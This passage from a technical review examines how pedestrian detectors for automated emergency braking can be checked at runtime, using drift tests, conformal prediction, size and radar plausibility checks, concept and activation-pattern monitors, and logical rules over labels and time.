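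Another difficulty is that false alarms accumulate when a test runs every day. At the 5 percent level, 30 daily tests produce 1.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 79 percent. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution did not change. The population stability index, a histogram-based measure, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm at every batch size, and in runs with strong drift, it detected the drift on up to 90 percent of the days. MMD also gave few false alarms, but with its default settings it detected almost none of the drift Singh introduced.

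When false alarms are a problem, Singh recommends the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. According to the paper's text, this reduced false alarms substantially, but the detailed tables list the same counts with and without it. Census records are also much simpler than images, but the MMD result still gives developers a reason to try their own drift test on a known change, such as replayed foggy images, before they take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the data have not drifted.

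### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each output a margin and guarantees how often the margin will contain the truth. It works with any trained network, but developers need a calibration set of labelled cases that they did not use for training.

Suppose they have 99 pedestrians at known distances and want 90 percent coverage. They calculate the detector's error for each person, sort the errors by size, and take the 90th smallest, say 1.2 metres. From then on the system reports every distance as "plus or minus 1.2 metres". In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the margin q is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee for a new input X with true distance Y is

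Pr[F(X) − q ≤ Y ≤ F(X) + q] ≥ 1 − α

When the new pedestrian's error is ranked with the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. This proof makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

It does need exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same however the cases are reordered. Independent cases from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones, such as cards dealt from a shuffled pack, where each card changes the odds for the next but every order is equally likely. If the developers calibrate in summer and the car drives in winter, the new error may be more likely to rank high, and the proof no longer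 holds.

A low miss rate also requires many calibration cases. With 99 cases, the lowest possible rate is 1 percent, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 cases.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a detector's bounding boxes in three driving-image datasets. Each of 100 random splits used 80 percent of the predictions for calibration and 20 percent for testing. The permitted miss rate was 10 percent for each of a box's four coordinates. A miss on any coordinate counts as a miss for the whole box, so the guaranteed coverage for a box is 1 − 4 · 0.1, or 60 percent. The measured coverage was between 69 and 75 percent.

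They also scaled each margin by the network's estimate of its uncertainty. On the KITTI driving images, this made the enlarged boxes tighter, raising their overlap with the true boxes from 75.0 to 80.4 percent. Coverage fell from 75 to 72 percent but remained above the guaranteed level.

Ries and colleagues present CODA, one of the three sets, as a test under distribution shift because they had trained the detector on other images. However, they both calibrated and tested on CODA, so the calibration and test cases remained exchangeable and the guarantee still applied. Coverage also includes only boxes that the detector drew, so a missed pedestrian does not lower it, although this is the worst error a detector can pass to an emergency brake.

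Video again raises the problem of correlated frames, so Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, treat a whole episode as one case. They simulated a robot at a crossing with three pedestrians and calibrated a camera-based monitor on 1,000 episodes, with a target of 90 percent. When the guarantee covered one random moment per episode, the monitor could certify a simple rule about clearance in front of the robot 98.9 percent of the time. When the guarantee had to cover every moment of an episode at once, this fell to 54.2 percent, although the robot had kept the rule throughout. The whole-episode figure is the relevant one for braking a car, because the guarantee must hold throughout the drive.

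### What happens when conditions change

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how a change in weather affects such a guarantee. An object detector gives each possible object a score, and the system keeps those above a threshold. Taylor and colleagues used a relative of conformal prediction to choose the highest threshold τ that should keep the average share of missed objects within a budget of 20 percent:

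n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

R(τ) is the average share of objects that the detector misses in n calibration images. It includes objects that the detector never finds, which the coverage figure of Ries and colleagues excludes.

On DAWN, a collection of traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog and exceeded the miss budget there in 98 percent of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow lowered the miss rate to between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a brake that acts on every detection.

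These are early results from unfinished work, with only 889 usable DAWN images. The objects also include vehicles, so the miss rate for pedestrians alone could be higher or lower. Separate thresholds also require the system to know the current weather, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog. Developers could instead use the most cautious threshold in all conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested such a worst-case method on data from 26 domains. Coverage met its target in every test environment but was much higher than necessary. For the car, this approach would extend the night-time false alarms to clear days.

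A shift between calibration and test data can raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment on predicting vehicle paths, with calibration on slow traffic and testing on vehicles moving at 5 m/s or more. Coverage rose from 89.7 to 99.8 percent because fast vehicles mostly drive straight and are easier to predict. The paper concludes that coverage never falls under a shift in speed, but the experiment tested only a shift from harder to easier cases. Calibrating on fast traffic might well produce margins that are too narrow for slow traffic.

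Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the calibration and operating data distributions. A guarantee under shift would therefore need an upper bound on that distance, but the classifier test of Lu and colleagues gives a lower bound. Drift tests can give reason to doubt the guarantee, but a test that finds no drift does not show that the guarantee holds.

### How a satisfied constraint can mislead

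**The reference distribution can be wrong.** Suppose the expected height of 1.70 metres comes from a medical survey that measured people barefoot, but the people the detector sees wear shoes that add 3 cm. A perfect detector would report a mean of 1.73 metres, while one that underestimates every height by 3 cm would match the reference exactly.

Violation bounds have the same weakness. Suppose the detector violates its constraint in 1 of 10,000 encounters by day and 10 of 10,000 at night. If a tenth of the test encounters are at night, the overall rate is 1.9 in 10,000. If four tenths of the car's later encounters are at night, the rate is 4.6 in 10,000, although the detector has not changed. Developers can correct for this by weighting the rate in each condition by its share of real traffic, but only for conditions that the test includes. Kaindl and Kramer suggest separate distributions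 for separate contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city. Such estimates also matter when developers judge whether a set of constraints is sufficient.

**Averages can hide dangerous failures on a subgroup.** Only about 1 percent of the adult and child boxes in nuScenes show children. If adults average 1.70 metres and children 1.20, a detector that misses every child raises the mean reported height by half a centimetre, which is about one standard error for a sample of 400 people. The bound from the 30,000 failure-free trials has a similar weakness. If 300 of those trials involved children, the bound for children is 3/300, or 1 percent, a hundred times weaker than the bound for everyone. Developers who want the same assurance for children need 30,000 failure-free encounters with children. Conformal guarantees have the same limitation, because, as *Scaling Full Conformal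 Image Classifiers* (2026) points out, overall coverage does not imply coverage of any particular subgroup.

**Rare events.** Suppose a detector always fails in a situation that occurs in 1 of 100,000 encounters, such as a child running out between parked cars in heavy rain. A test with 30,000 encounters has a 74 percent chance of not including the situation. A larger test from the same distribution would not help, because the detector would still satisfy the bound of 1 in 10,000. Salay and Czarnecki propose giving high-risk inputs a larger share of the data set. Such a set no longer follows D, so the developers should report its results separately or weight them by how often each situation occurs.

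**Confidence scores mistaken for probabilities.** Object detectors give each bounding box a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine out of ten such boxes contain a real object. To measure the actual fraction, developers have to collect many boxes with similar scores and count those that contain a real object.

Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the detector's outputs into probabilities. Their rule keeps a box if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user will accept to avoid one miss. For λ = 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. On BDD100K validation images, the model's probabilities were accurate to within 0.11 percentage points on average. In the foggy DAWN images, however, 17 percent of the boxes given a probability near 9.1 percent were real objects. In fog, the rule would therefore discard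 boxes just below the cut-off even though about one in six might be real.

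## Writing pattern-based constraints

Unlike a height distribution, a body outline can be used to check a single detection. The formal definition that Salay and Czarnecki require must specify which shapes the outline includes, how far a program may stretch, shift or turn them, and how much of the figure may lie outside the outline. These choices determine which detections pass. For example, with a limit of 5 percent outside, a woman under a large umbrella might fail, and with a limit of 20 percent, a dustbin with a bag on top might pass.

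### The grounding problem

Developers could also describe the body in logic instead of drawing it. Salay and Czarnecki write out their sufficient condition for a pedestrian like this:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". As printed, the formula doesn't connect the head to anything and leaves out the standing posture, so it would accept a body whose head lay beside it. These errors are easy to fix, but it is much harder to give a program a way to decide whether Leg(l) holds for some group of pixels. Legs can be hidden by a long coat or a pushchair, or be the same grey as the road. Defining a leg as a thigh, a knee and a foot leaves this grounding problem unsolved, because nobody can fully specify those three terms either.

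Salay and Czarnecki propose a language closer to the sensor data, such as a wire-frame figure with joints, which matches people's idea of a body and which a program can lay over an image. Their four criteria for specifications rule out several simpler choices. An album of pedestrian photographs fails the first criterion, abstraction, because it covers only the cases in it. The phrase "roughly human-shaped" fails because it has no formal meaning. A trained classifier defines an exact set of images, but it is not interpretable because a person cannot tell from its weights where the set ends. The last criterion, automated reasoning, would let a program answer questions such as whether any permitted outline is wider than it is tall.

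### Body models

The 2018 report's own candidate is the deformable part model, an older detection method that treats a body as a set of templates held together by springs. For each part i, a program searches for the position p with the best balance between resemblance and displacement, then adds up the results:

score = Σᵢ maxₚ [ matchᵢ(p) − cᵢ · |p − aᵢ|² ]

Here aᵢ is where the part should be, and cᵢ is the stiffness of its spring. The image fits the pattern if the score reaches a threshold.

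Suppose every spring has a stiffness of 0.01 (all numbers here are invented). A walking man's torso scores 1.0 against its template and is exactly where expected. His head scores 1.2 but is 2 pixels off, which subtracts 0.04, and his legs score 1.5 but are 10 pixels off, which subtracts 1.0. His total is 1.0 + 1.16 + 0.5 = 2.66. A wheelchair user with the same torso and head scores, but only 0.1 for her legs, totals 2.26. A threshold of 2.5 would exclude her, while a threshold of 2.0 would include her but also a coat and hat on a stand that total 2.1. The logical formula can't be adjusted in this way, because one missing leg makes it false.

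A pose-estimation network can mark keypoints such as hips, knees and ankles, and an ordinary program can check their geometry. A rule might require thigh and shin lengths to differ by no more than 40 percent. But a shin pointing towards the camera looks very short in a flat image, so a correctly detected runner could fail the check. Developers would have to estimate joint positions in three dimensions or relax the rule.

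Both methods let engineers inspect how the parts fit together, but they still rely on examples to link each part to the pixels. Salay and Czarnecki concede that training shapes part of a deformable part model, but still count it as a specification language because people can read it.

### Size in the image

A size check needs no body parts at all. An ideal camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, shows an upright object of height H at distance d with a height in the image of

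h = f · H / d

In a hypothetical example, a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian is reported at 20 metres. If developers allow heights from 1.0 to 2.44 metres (the 8-foot limit), the box around the pedestrian must be between 1,000 · 1.0/20 = 50 and 1,000 · 2.44/20 = 122 pixels high.

| What is in the box | Visible height | Box at 20 m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in the open | 1.70 m | 85 pixels | Passes |
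| Wheelchair user | 1.30 m | 65 pixels | Passes |
| Dustbin | 1.10 m | 55 pixels | Passes |
| Adult tying a shoelace | 0.90 m | 45 pixels | Fails |
| Toddler | 0.85 m | 43 pixels | Fails |
| Adult behind a parked car | 0.80 m | 40 pixels | Fails |
| Street performer on stilts | 3.05 m | 153 pixels | Fails |

An adult partly hidden behind a car can fail a lower limit on box size even when the box is correct. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* that many data sets, including the KITTI driving images, box only the visible part of an object, and a detector trained on them will do the same. Developers could apply the limit only to people in full view, but the system would then need a way to recognise when a person is partly hidden. Toddlers and people stepping out from behind parked cars are among those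 an emergency brake most needs to detect, so the system should not discard a detection merely because its box is too small.

The check also misses many dangerous errors in distance, especially for children. The adult's 85-pixel box still passes at a reported distance of 28.7 metres. A child 1.10 metres tall at the same 20 metres has a box 55 pixels high, which passes at reported distances of up to 44 metres. If the detector estimates distance by assuming everyone is 1.70 metres tall, the calculated height is always 1.70 metres and the check can never fail, so the distance has to come from another source, such as radar.

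### Expected sensor signatures

A reported object also implies certain sensor readings, which a program can compare with the actual ones. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes such a check for cars. In it, a neural network takes the points from a single radar measurement and reports a box with a position, size and heading. Just before a crash, an error in the heading matters because the car uses the heading to predict the other vehicle's path, and there may be no time to average over several measurements.

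A physical model then calculates what the radar should receive from a car in that box. It finds which sides face the sensor, divides the edges into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres, and estimates the strength and number of reflections from each cell. Reflections weaken with the fourth power of the distance, and they are also weaker when the surface is at a slant. The model treats wheels separately because the parts of a turning tyre move at different speeds, which produces extra radar points.

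The program compares the expected and observed distributions of the points' displacement, number and intensity for each side of the car, and for three layers reaching 30 centimetres inwards. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose the model predicts 50, 30 and 20 percent of the points in three neighbouring cells, and the radar measures 20, 30 and 50 percent. Moving 30 percent of the points by two cells makes the distributions equal, so the distance is 0.3 · 2 = 0.6.

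The program repeats the comparison for 21 headings, from 10 degrees to one side of the network's estimate to 10 degrees to the other. It averages the distances for each feature, rescales them so that the best of the 21 headings gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and adds the three features:

S(θ) = W_displacement(θ) + W_count(θ) + W_intensity(θ)

The heading with the lowest S replaces the network's heading. In one test frame, the network's heading scored about 1.7, and the lowest-scoring heading was 6 degrees away.

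On 1,192 test frames, the correction reduced the root-mean-square error by 19 percent, from 5.28 to 4.29 degrees. The share of frames with an error of at least 5 degrees fell from 23.7 to 15.9 percent. Engert and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, but their test treats every frame as independent, even though the frames come from only about ten runs of roughly 120 frames each. All the recordings show the same car indoors, captured by a stationary sensor with a range of 25 metres.

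The physical model also makes errors. When the researchers gave it the true heading, it still turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average, even on the recordings that had supplied its parameters. The network's average error on the test frames was 3.50 degrees, so the correction must sometimes make a good estimate worse. One in twenty of the network's errors exceeded 11 degrees, which is more than the search can fully correct.

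Despite the paper's title, the module does not decide whether a detection is plausible. Because of the rescaling, S only ranks the 21 headings against one another, so one heading would still rank first if the network drew a box around a pile of scrap metal. A plausibility check for the brake would need an absolute limit on the distance. It would also need a new physical model, since pedestrians have swinging limbs instead of flat sides and wheels. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) comes closer to such a check. It looks for false three-dimensional detections by using optimisation to test whether detections are consistent across several sensor streams.

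### Concepts read from a network

Keser (2023) defines the plausibility of a network as the degree to which its outputs agree with established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. If the network reports a person, the relevant knowledge could be that people have heads and legs. Keser and colleagues check plausibility with a concept bottleneck model, a small network that scores named concepts and then classifies the object from those scores alone. The concepts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars.

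The checker cuts each reported box out of the image, filters out colour and lighting while keeping edges, scores the concepts, and derives a class. If the detector reported a person and the checker derives a different class, the checker raises an alarm. An engineer can then see which concepts were missing.

The word "leg" still has no definition here beyond the labelled examples in Broden, an image collection with labels for object parts. On Broden's test images, the checker is right about legs 90.4 percent of the time. It classifies people correctly 87.4 percent of the time.

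Results on real detector errors were much more uneven. The researchers first ran the detector YOLOv5 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and looked for hallucinated people, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled person. The checker raised an alarm for only 4 percent of about 3,000 cases. However, the researchers inspected more than 50 of the misses by hand and found that most reflected missing or inaccurate labels. The 4 percent therefore probably understates the checker's ability, but nobody can tell by how much without correcting the labels.

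In the second test, on KITTI, boxes that were too small or in the wrong place also counted as errors. At first, the checker found 1 percent of the false pedestrian boxes from another detector, SqueezeDet. Keser and colleagues then trained it further on boxes that SqueezeDet had drawn on the training images, each marked as correct or false, after which it found 95 percent. Of its alarms, 72 percent were justified, and the rest flagged correct detections. However, the checker had now learned SqueezeDet's typical mistakes, so it might need retraining whenever the developers replace that detector.

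A checker that uses only the image inside a bounding box cannot detect some errors. If the box contains half a person, the detector may have drawn the box badly, or a tree may be hiding the other half.

### Reference examples

Developers can avoid naming parts altogether by supplying example images. An encoder, a network trained on many images, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, build specifications on this. A basic condition holds if the current embedding z is close enough to at least one embedding g in a set G of references:

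min over g in G of d(z, g) ≤ ε

Embedding temporal logic combines such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until". In the paper's worked example, the reference images show an empty robot gripper, and the specification is that the gripper must always be empty. Over four time steps the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With ε at 0.409, the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02. "Always" takes the smallest margin, which is negative, so the specification fails at the last step, when the gripper has grasped an object.

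The threshold ε determines what the condition means, and Kapoor and colleagues describe two ways to set it. Developers can choose the value with the best F1 score on labelled recordings. F1 combines precision, the share of reported matches that are real, with recall, the share of real matches that the monitor reports. Developers can also use conformal prediction, which takes the largest distance in each recording at which the concept was still present. They then set ε so that this largest distance in a new recording will stay below ε with a chosen probability. This limits how often the monitor misses real matches, but not how often it reports false ones.

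In 100 simulated drives of a small car towards or away from marked corners, the F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85 for single goals and for simple combinations of reaching and avoiding them. The conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The monitor recognised every case in which the car visited two corners in the right order. On simulated robot arms, the average F1 was 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other embedding methods, but it was only 0.593 for a task that involved sorting coloured blocks.

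Kapoor and colleagues also tested five recordings of real robots, where the monitor averaged 0.813 and got the order of the steps right in four. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B averaged 0.390, but it is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

None of the tests involved pedestrians. For the brake, the references might be images of people stepping out between parked cars, and the method would depend on whether the encoder separates these from images of people waiting between the cars. The paper acknowledges this dependence, and also that people can't yet fully interpret the conditions. An engineer can look at the reference images, but she can't tell from "within 0.409 of these" which other images meet the condition, so the method falls short of Salay and Czarnecki's interpretability criterion.

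### Activation patterns inside the network

Researchers use "pattern" both for patterns in the world, such as outlines, sizes and radar signatures, and for which neurons are active when a network processes an input. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace all others with zero, so each neuron is either on or off.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor by running the training images through the trained network again. For each correctly classified image, they store the on-off pattern of a layer near the output under the image's class. To allow for small differences, they also add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. With three neurons, a stored pattern 001 and γ = 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. In operation, it warns if the current pattern is not stored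 for the class the network has chosen.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19 percent of the validation images. With γ = 2, the monitor flagged 0.6 percent of the images, and 31.66 percent of those were errors. In 10,000 images, that is about 60 warnings and 19 detected errors. The other 100 errors had familiar patterns, so the monitor missed them. With γ = 0, the monitor would detect about 82 of the 119 errors but issue 766 warnings. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) refines the record by storing the interval in which each neuron's value lies.

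Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning always means the pattern is absent from the store. The answer may still be right, and an answer given without a warning may be wrong. For example, if a detector has learned to report mannequins as people, a mannequin in a shop window may well produce a familiar pattern and so trigger no warning.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) use activation patterns as specifications for formal proofs. Researchers usually prove that a network's answer stays the same for all images very close to a reference image. But on MNIST, new test images lie too far from the training images for such proofs to cover them. Geng and colleagues therefore describe each class by two sets of neurons. For a chosen share δ, the first set contains the neurons that are on for at least δ of the class's training images, and the second contains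 those that are on for at most 1 − δ. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in the first set is on and every neuron in the second is off, regardless of the state of the other neurons.

Lowering δ puts more neurons into the pattern and makes it harder to follow. Added up over the ten digits, the results for the 10,000 test images were:

| δ | Images that follow the pattern of their own digit | Cases in which an image follows another digit's pattern |
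|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A verification program can then try to prove a statement such as:

for every input x that follows the pattern for "1": F(x) = "1"

The patterns that Geng and colleagues verified covered up to 84 percent of the test images, while neighbourhoods of the training images covered none. However, the proof guarantees only which digit the network will output, not that the digit is correct. For example, one test image labelled 7 follows the verified pattern for "1", so the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 1, even if the writer meant a 7. Geng and colleagues use this image to show that data can be imperfect too. The label may indeed be wrong, but the proof cannot establish whether it is.

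*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) searches for smaller activation patterns, including in the image classifier VGG-19, and describes the states of the essential neurons as "empirical indicators of confident predictions", though a network can be confident in a wrong prediction. Unlike the outline of a body, activation patterns depend on the network's weights, so developers have to record them again after retraining.

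### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Most of these checks include a learned component, which can be wrong about the same images as the detector. In a hypothetical case, a detector reports 100 false pedestrians, and the checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of non-human objects in ordinary tests. If the checker's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, 10 false pedestrians would remain. But if 60 of the 100 were posters and mannequins, and the checker accepted 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, 58 would remain. The same problem affects any proof that relies on a learned condition to decide which inputs show a pedestrian.

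Keser and colleagues' experiments suggest that training the checker on different data is not enough. Deliberately changing its input with a colour filter helped far more. Without the filter, their concept checker recognised 89.3 percent of people in clean images, but only about 35 percent when they added artificial fog and 34 percent when they changed the brightness. A camera-based detector is likely to struggle in fog as well, so the checker would have failed when it was most needed for braking. With the filter, accuracy was about 85 percent in fog and 86 percent under changed brightness, but only 65 percent in snow.

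Replacing learned parts with physics is a stronger reply, since the projection formula also holds in fog. But a physical check can still inherit errors from its inputs. The size check needs the reported distance, and the radar model starts from the network's box. Engert and colleagues also fitted several of the radar model's parameters to the recordings used to train the network, so any peculiarities of that car and hall affect both.

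Salay and Czarnecki's interpretability criterion suggests a further reply, which is that people who can read the pattern can look for weaknesses it shares with the detector. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* (2024) offers a method for measuring which body parts a pedestrian detector relies on and demonstrates it on images from the driving simulator CARLA. If a detector depended mainly on heads, for instance, a checker that also looks for heads would add little when an umbrella hides them.

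Whichever reply developers rely on, they should measure the checker on the detector's actual errors. An ordinary accuracy test can be misleading. The checker that recognised 87 percent of people on Broden caught only 1 percent of SqueezeDet's false pedestrian boxes before further training. Some of that gap probably comes from badly placed boxes around real people, which the checker had not learned to reject, but those errors would also reach the brake.

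The size, radar and concept checks all start from a box the detector has reported, so they cannot catch pedestrians it misses, and these need a separate test. To find a missed person, a checker would have to search the whole image, which would make it a second pedestrian detector that also lacks a complete specification.

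## Writing context-based constraints

Context-based constraints use information from outside the bounding box. For example, a mannequin can pass every check on outline, size and body parts because it is modelled on a human body, but its position behind a shop window distinguishes it from a pedestrian. Context-based constraints can also reveal some missed pedestrians. If the detector reported a woman in the road a tenth of a second ago and reports nobody now, one of the two outputs is probably wrong.

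### Placing an output in its surroundings

The detector draws a box in an image, but the rule that pedestrians are within X metres of the road concerns positions on the ground. To apply it, a checking program needs the wider description of the scene that Salay and Czarnecki call for. This could be a map of fixed things such as kerbs, crossings and buildings. It could also be a set of object tracks, which record each object's movement by linking the boxes around it in successive images, or a scene graph, which describes a single moment as a network with a node for each object and an edge for each relation between two objects, such as "on" or "behind".

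The road rule needs only a map:

Pedestrian(p) ⇒ distance(position(p), road) ≤ X

To check it, a program turns the box and the reported distance into a position relative to the car, adds the car's own position and heading, and measures how far the result is from the nearest road edge on the map. Every step adds an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical error (standard deviation) is 1.0 metre for the pedestrian's position, 0.5 for the car's, 0.3 for the map, and 0.7 for a one-degree error in heading at 40 metres. If these errors are independent, the typical error of the measured distance to the road is

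√(1.0² + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.35 metres

With X set at 5 metres, the check would wrongly flag 23 percent of people who stand 4 metres from the road. To wrongly flag only one in a thousand people who stand exactly 5 metres away, the developers would have to raise the limit on the measured distance to 9.2 metres, which would let in many of the shop fronts they wanted to exclude. The errors may also be correlated across pedestrians. A wrong heading shifts everyone in the image the same way, so a single fault could cause the check to wrongly flag several real people at once.

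The choice of X also depends on the hazard. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 2.2 seconds to stop, including the half-second delay. Someone running at 5 m/s covers 11 metres in that time. A brake that ignored everyone more than 5 metres from the road could therefore ignore a person who ends up in front of the car.

### Rules over labels

The simplest context-based constraints relate the labels that a network gives to one object, such as what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 such rules for a collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Every box in the videos has some of 41 labels, which cover 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations. Two of the rules are

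¬Red ∨ ¬Green

Pedestrian ∨ ¬PushObject

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The first formula prohibits a traffic light from being red and green at once. The second is equivalent to "if an agent pushes an object, the agent is a pedestrian". Of the 243 rules, 214 only prohibit a pair of labels from occurring together.

Together, the rules allow only 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) possible combinations of 41 labels, or about one in 440,000. But a permitted combination can still be wrong for the image. For example, "Pedestrian, waiting to cross, left pavement" satisfies every rule even if the box contains a bus.

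Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video-recognition models on the data and counted how often their predictions broke at least one rule. Each model scores every label and predicts those that score above a threshold. At the lowest threshold tested, 0.1, more than 90 percent of predictions broke a rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99 percent. All six models labelled some traffic lights both red and green. Accuracy did not reliably predict compliance. For example, RCGRU was more accurate than C2D, with a mean average precision of 30.8 against 27.6, but it broke the rules more often.

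Many of the violations in the 90 percent figure were probably predictions with no labels, so the figure does not show that nine out of ten predictions were contradictory. Two of the rules require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location, so a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules. Most predictions broke about two, and the share of violations was highest at the threshold where the fewest labels count. Failing to label a pedestrian is still a failure, but a different one from labelling her as both a pedestrian and a bus.

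How the researchers chose the rules also affects what a violation means. They wrote an initial set by hand, removed any rule that followed from the others, and kept only those that every label in the data satisfied, so that the rules and data were consistent. The last step removed at least one true rule, that an agent cannot move both towards the car and away from it, because some incorrect labels violated it.

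The same step can keep rules that are false outside the data. One of the 243 is that a cyclist cannot brake. Cyclists do brake, but the data set's description of "brake" mentions lit brake lights, and evidently nobody gave a cyclist that label. Another is that a red traffic light cannot be amber, although British lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. These rules correctly describe how people labelled the videos. Developers who reuse them in a car should also check each one against real traffic, or the monitor will report errors whenever a British light is about to turn green.

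### Relations in a scene graph

Labels on a single box cannot express the shop-window rule, because it involves two objects. In a scene graph, developers can write it as

Pedestrian(p) ⇒ ¬∃w: ShopWindow(w) ∧ Behind(p, w)

In words, no pedestrian is behind a shop window. The relation "behind" is the difficult part, because a woman walking past a shop and a mannequin inside it both overlap the window in the image, so the program has to compare distances. Suppose the woman walks 0.8 metres in front of the glass, directly between it and the camera. A detector that overstates her distance by 1 metre places her inside the shop. This error is well within the 3-metre allowance derived for the brake, so a detector can be accurate enough for braking but not for the shop-window rule.

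Developers could avoid the problem of the employee in the window with the constraint "do not brake for a figure behind a shop window", because neither a mannequin nor an employee can step into the road through intact glass. The system would not have to classify the figure, but it would still have to detect the glass correctly. If it wrongly placed a person on the pavement behind a window, the car would not brake for them.

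A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, could judge directly whether a figure is behind glass. Developers would not have to compare distances, but they would be adding another learned component, with no definition of "behind" that an engineer could inspect. The small model that Kapoor and colleagues tested on robot recordings did poorly at a similar task, but a newer one may do better. Before relying on one, developers would need to test it on hard cases, such as people standing close to a window and people reflected in it.

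### Rules over time

Comparing successive outputs can reveal errors that no single image would show. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) proposes a very flexible way to write such checks. A model assertion is any function of a model's inputs and outputs that indicates when an error may be occurring. One example is a function that responds when an object in a video rapidly changes class. For the brake, it could be

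changes(class(o), last 3 seconds) ≤ 1

where o is a tracked object. The paper evaluates assertions on four real-world tasks, with video, laser scans (lidar) and heart recordings. It finds that they can detect errors the model makes with high confidence, which a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty would miss. It also uses failed assertions to generate approximate labels automatically, and retraining with these labels improved model quality by up to 46 percent in relative terms.

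A formal logic would give such rules a fixed meaning. However, ordinary temporal logics describe a fixed list of signals, while the number of objects in a camera image keeps changing. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic that can refer to every object in an image, record when it appeared, and compare its bounding box with those in other images. The accompanying program checks such rules while the system runs.

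One of their rules requires detections to be consistent. For every object o in frame t:

score(o, t) > 0.8 and o is away from the image margins ⇒ o is in frame t − 1 with score > 0.7

The margin condition allows for objects that have just entered the camera's view. The rule works backwards, from the present frame to the one before. Developers could also write a forward version, in which an object away from the margins that scores above 0.8 in one frame must score above 0.7 in the next. The following invented track shows the difference. A child steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the image, and the camera takes ten frames a second.

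| Frame | Score for the child | Backward rule | Forward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | Does not apply, score too low | Does not apply, no earlier score |
| 2 | 0.85 | Broken, previous score only 0.62 | Does not apply, previous score too low |
| 3 | 0.91 | Met | Met |
| 4 | No detection | Does not apply, nothing to check | Broken |
| 5 | 0.88 | Broken, no previous detection | Does not apply, no previous detection |
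| 6 | 0.90 | Met | Met |
| 7 | 0.75 | Does not apply, score too low | Met |

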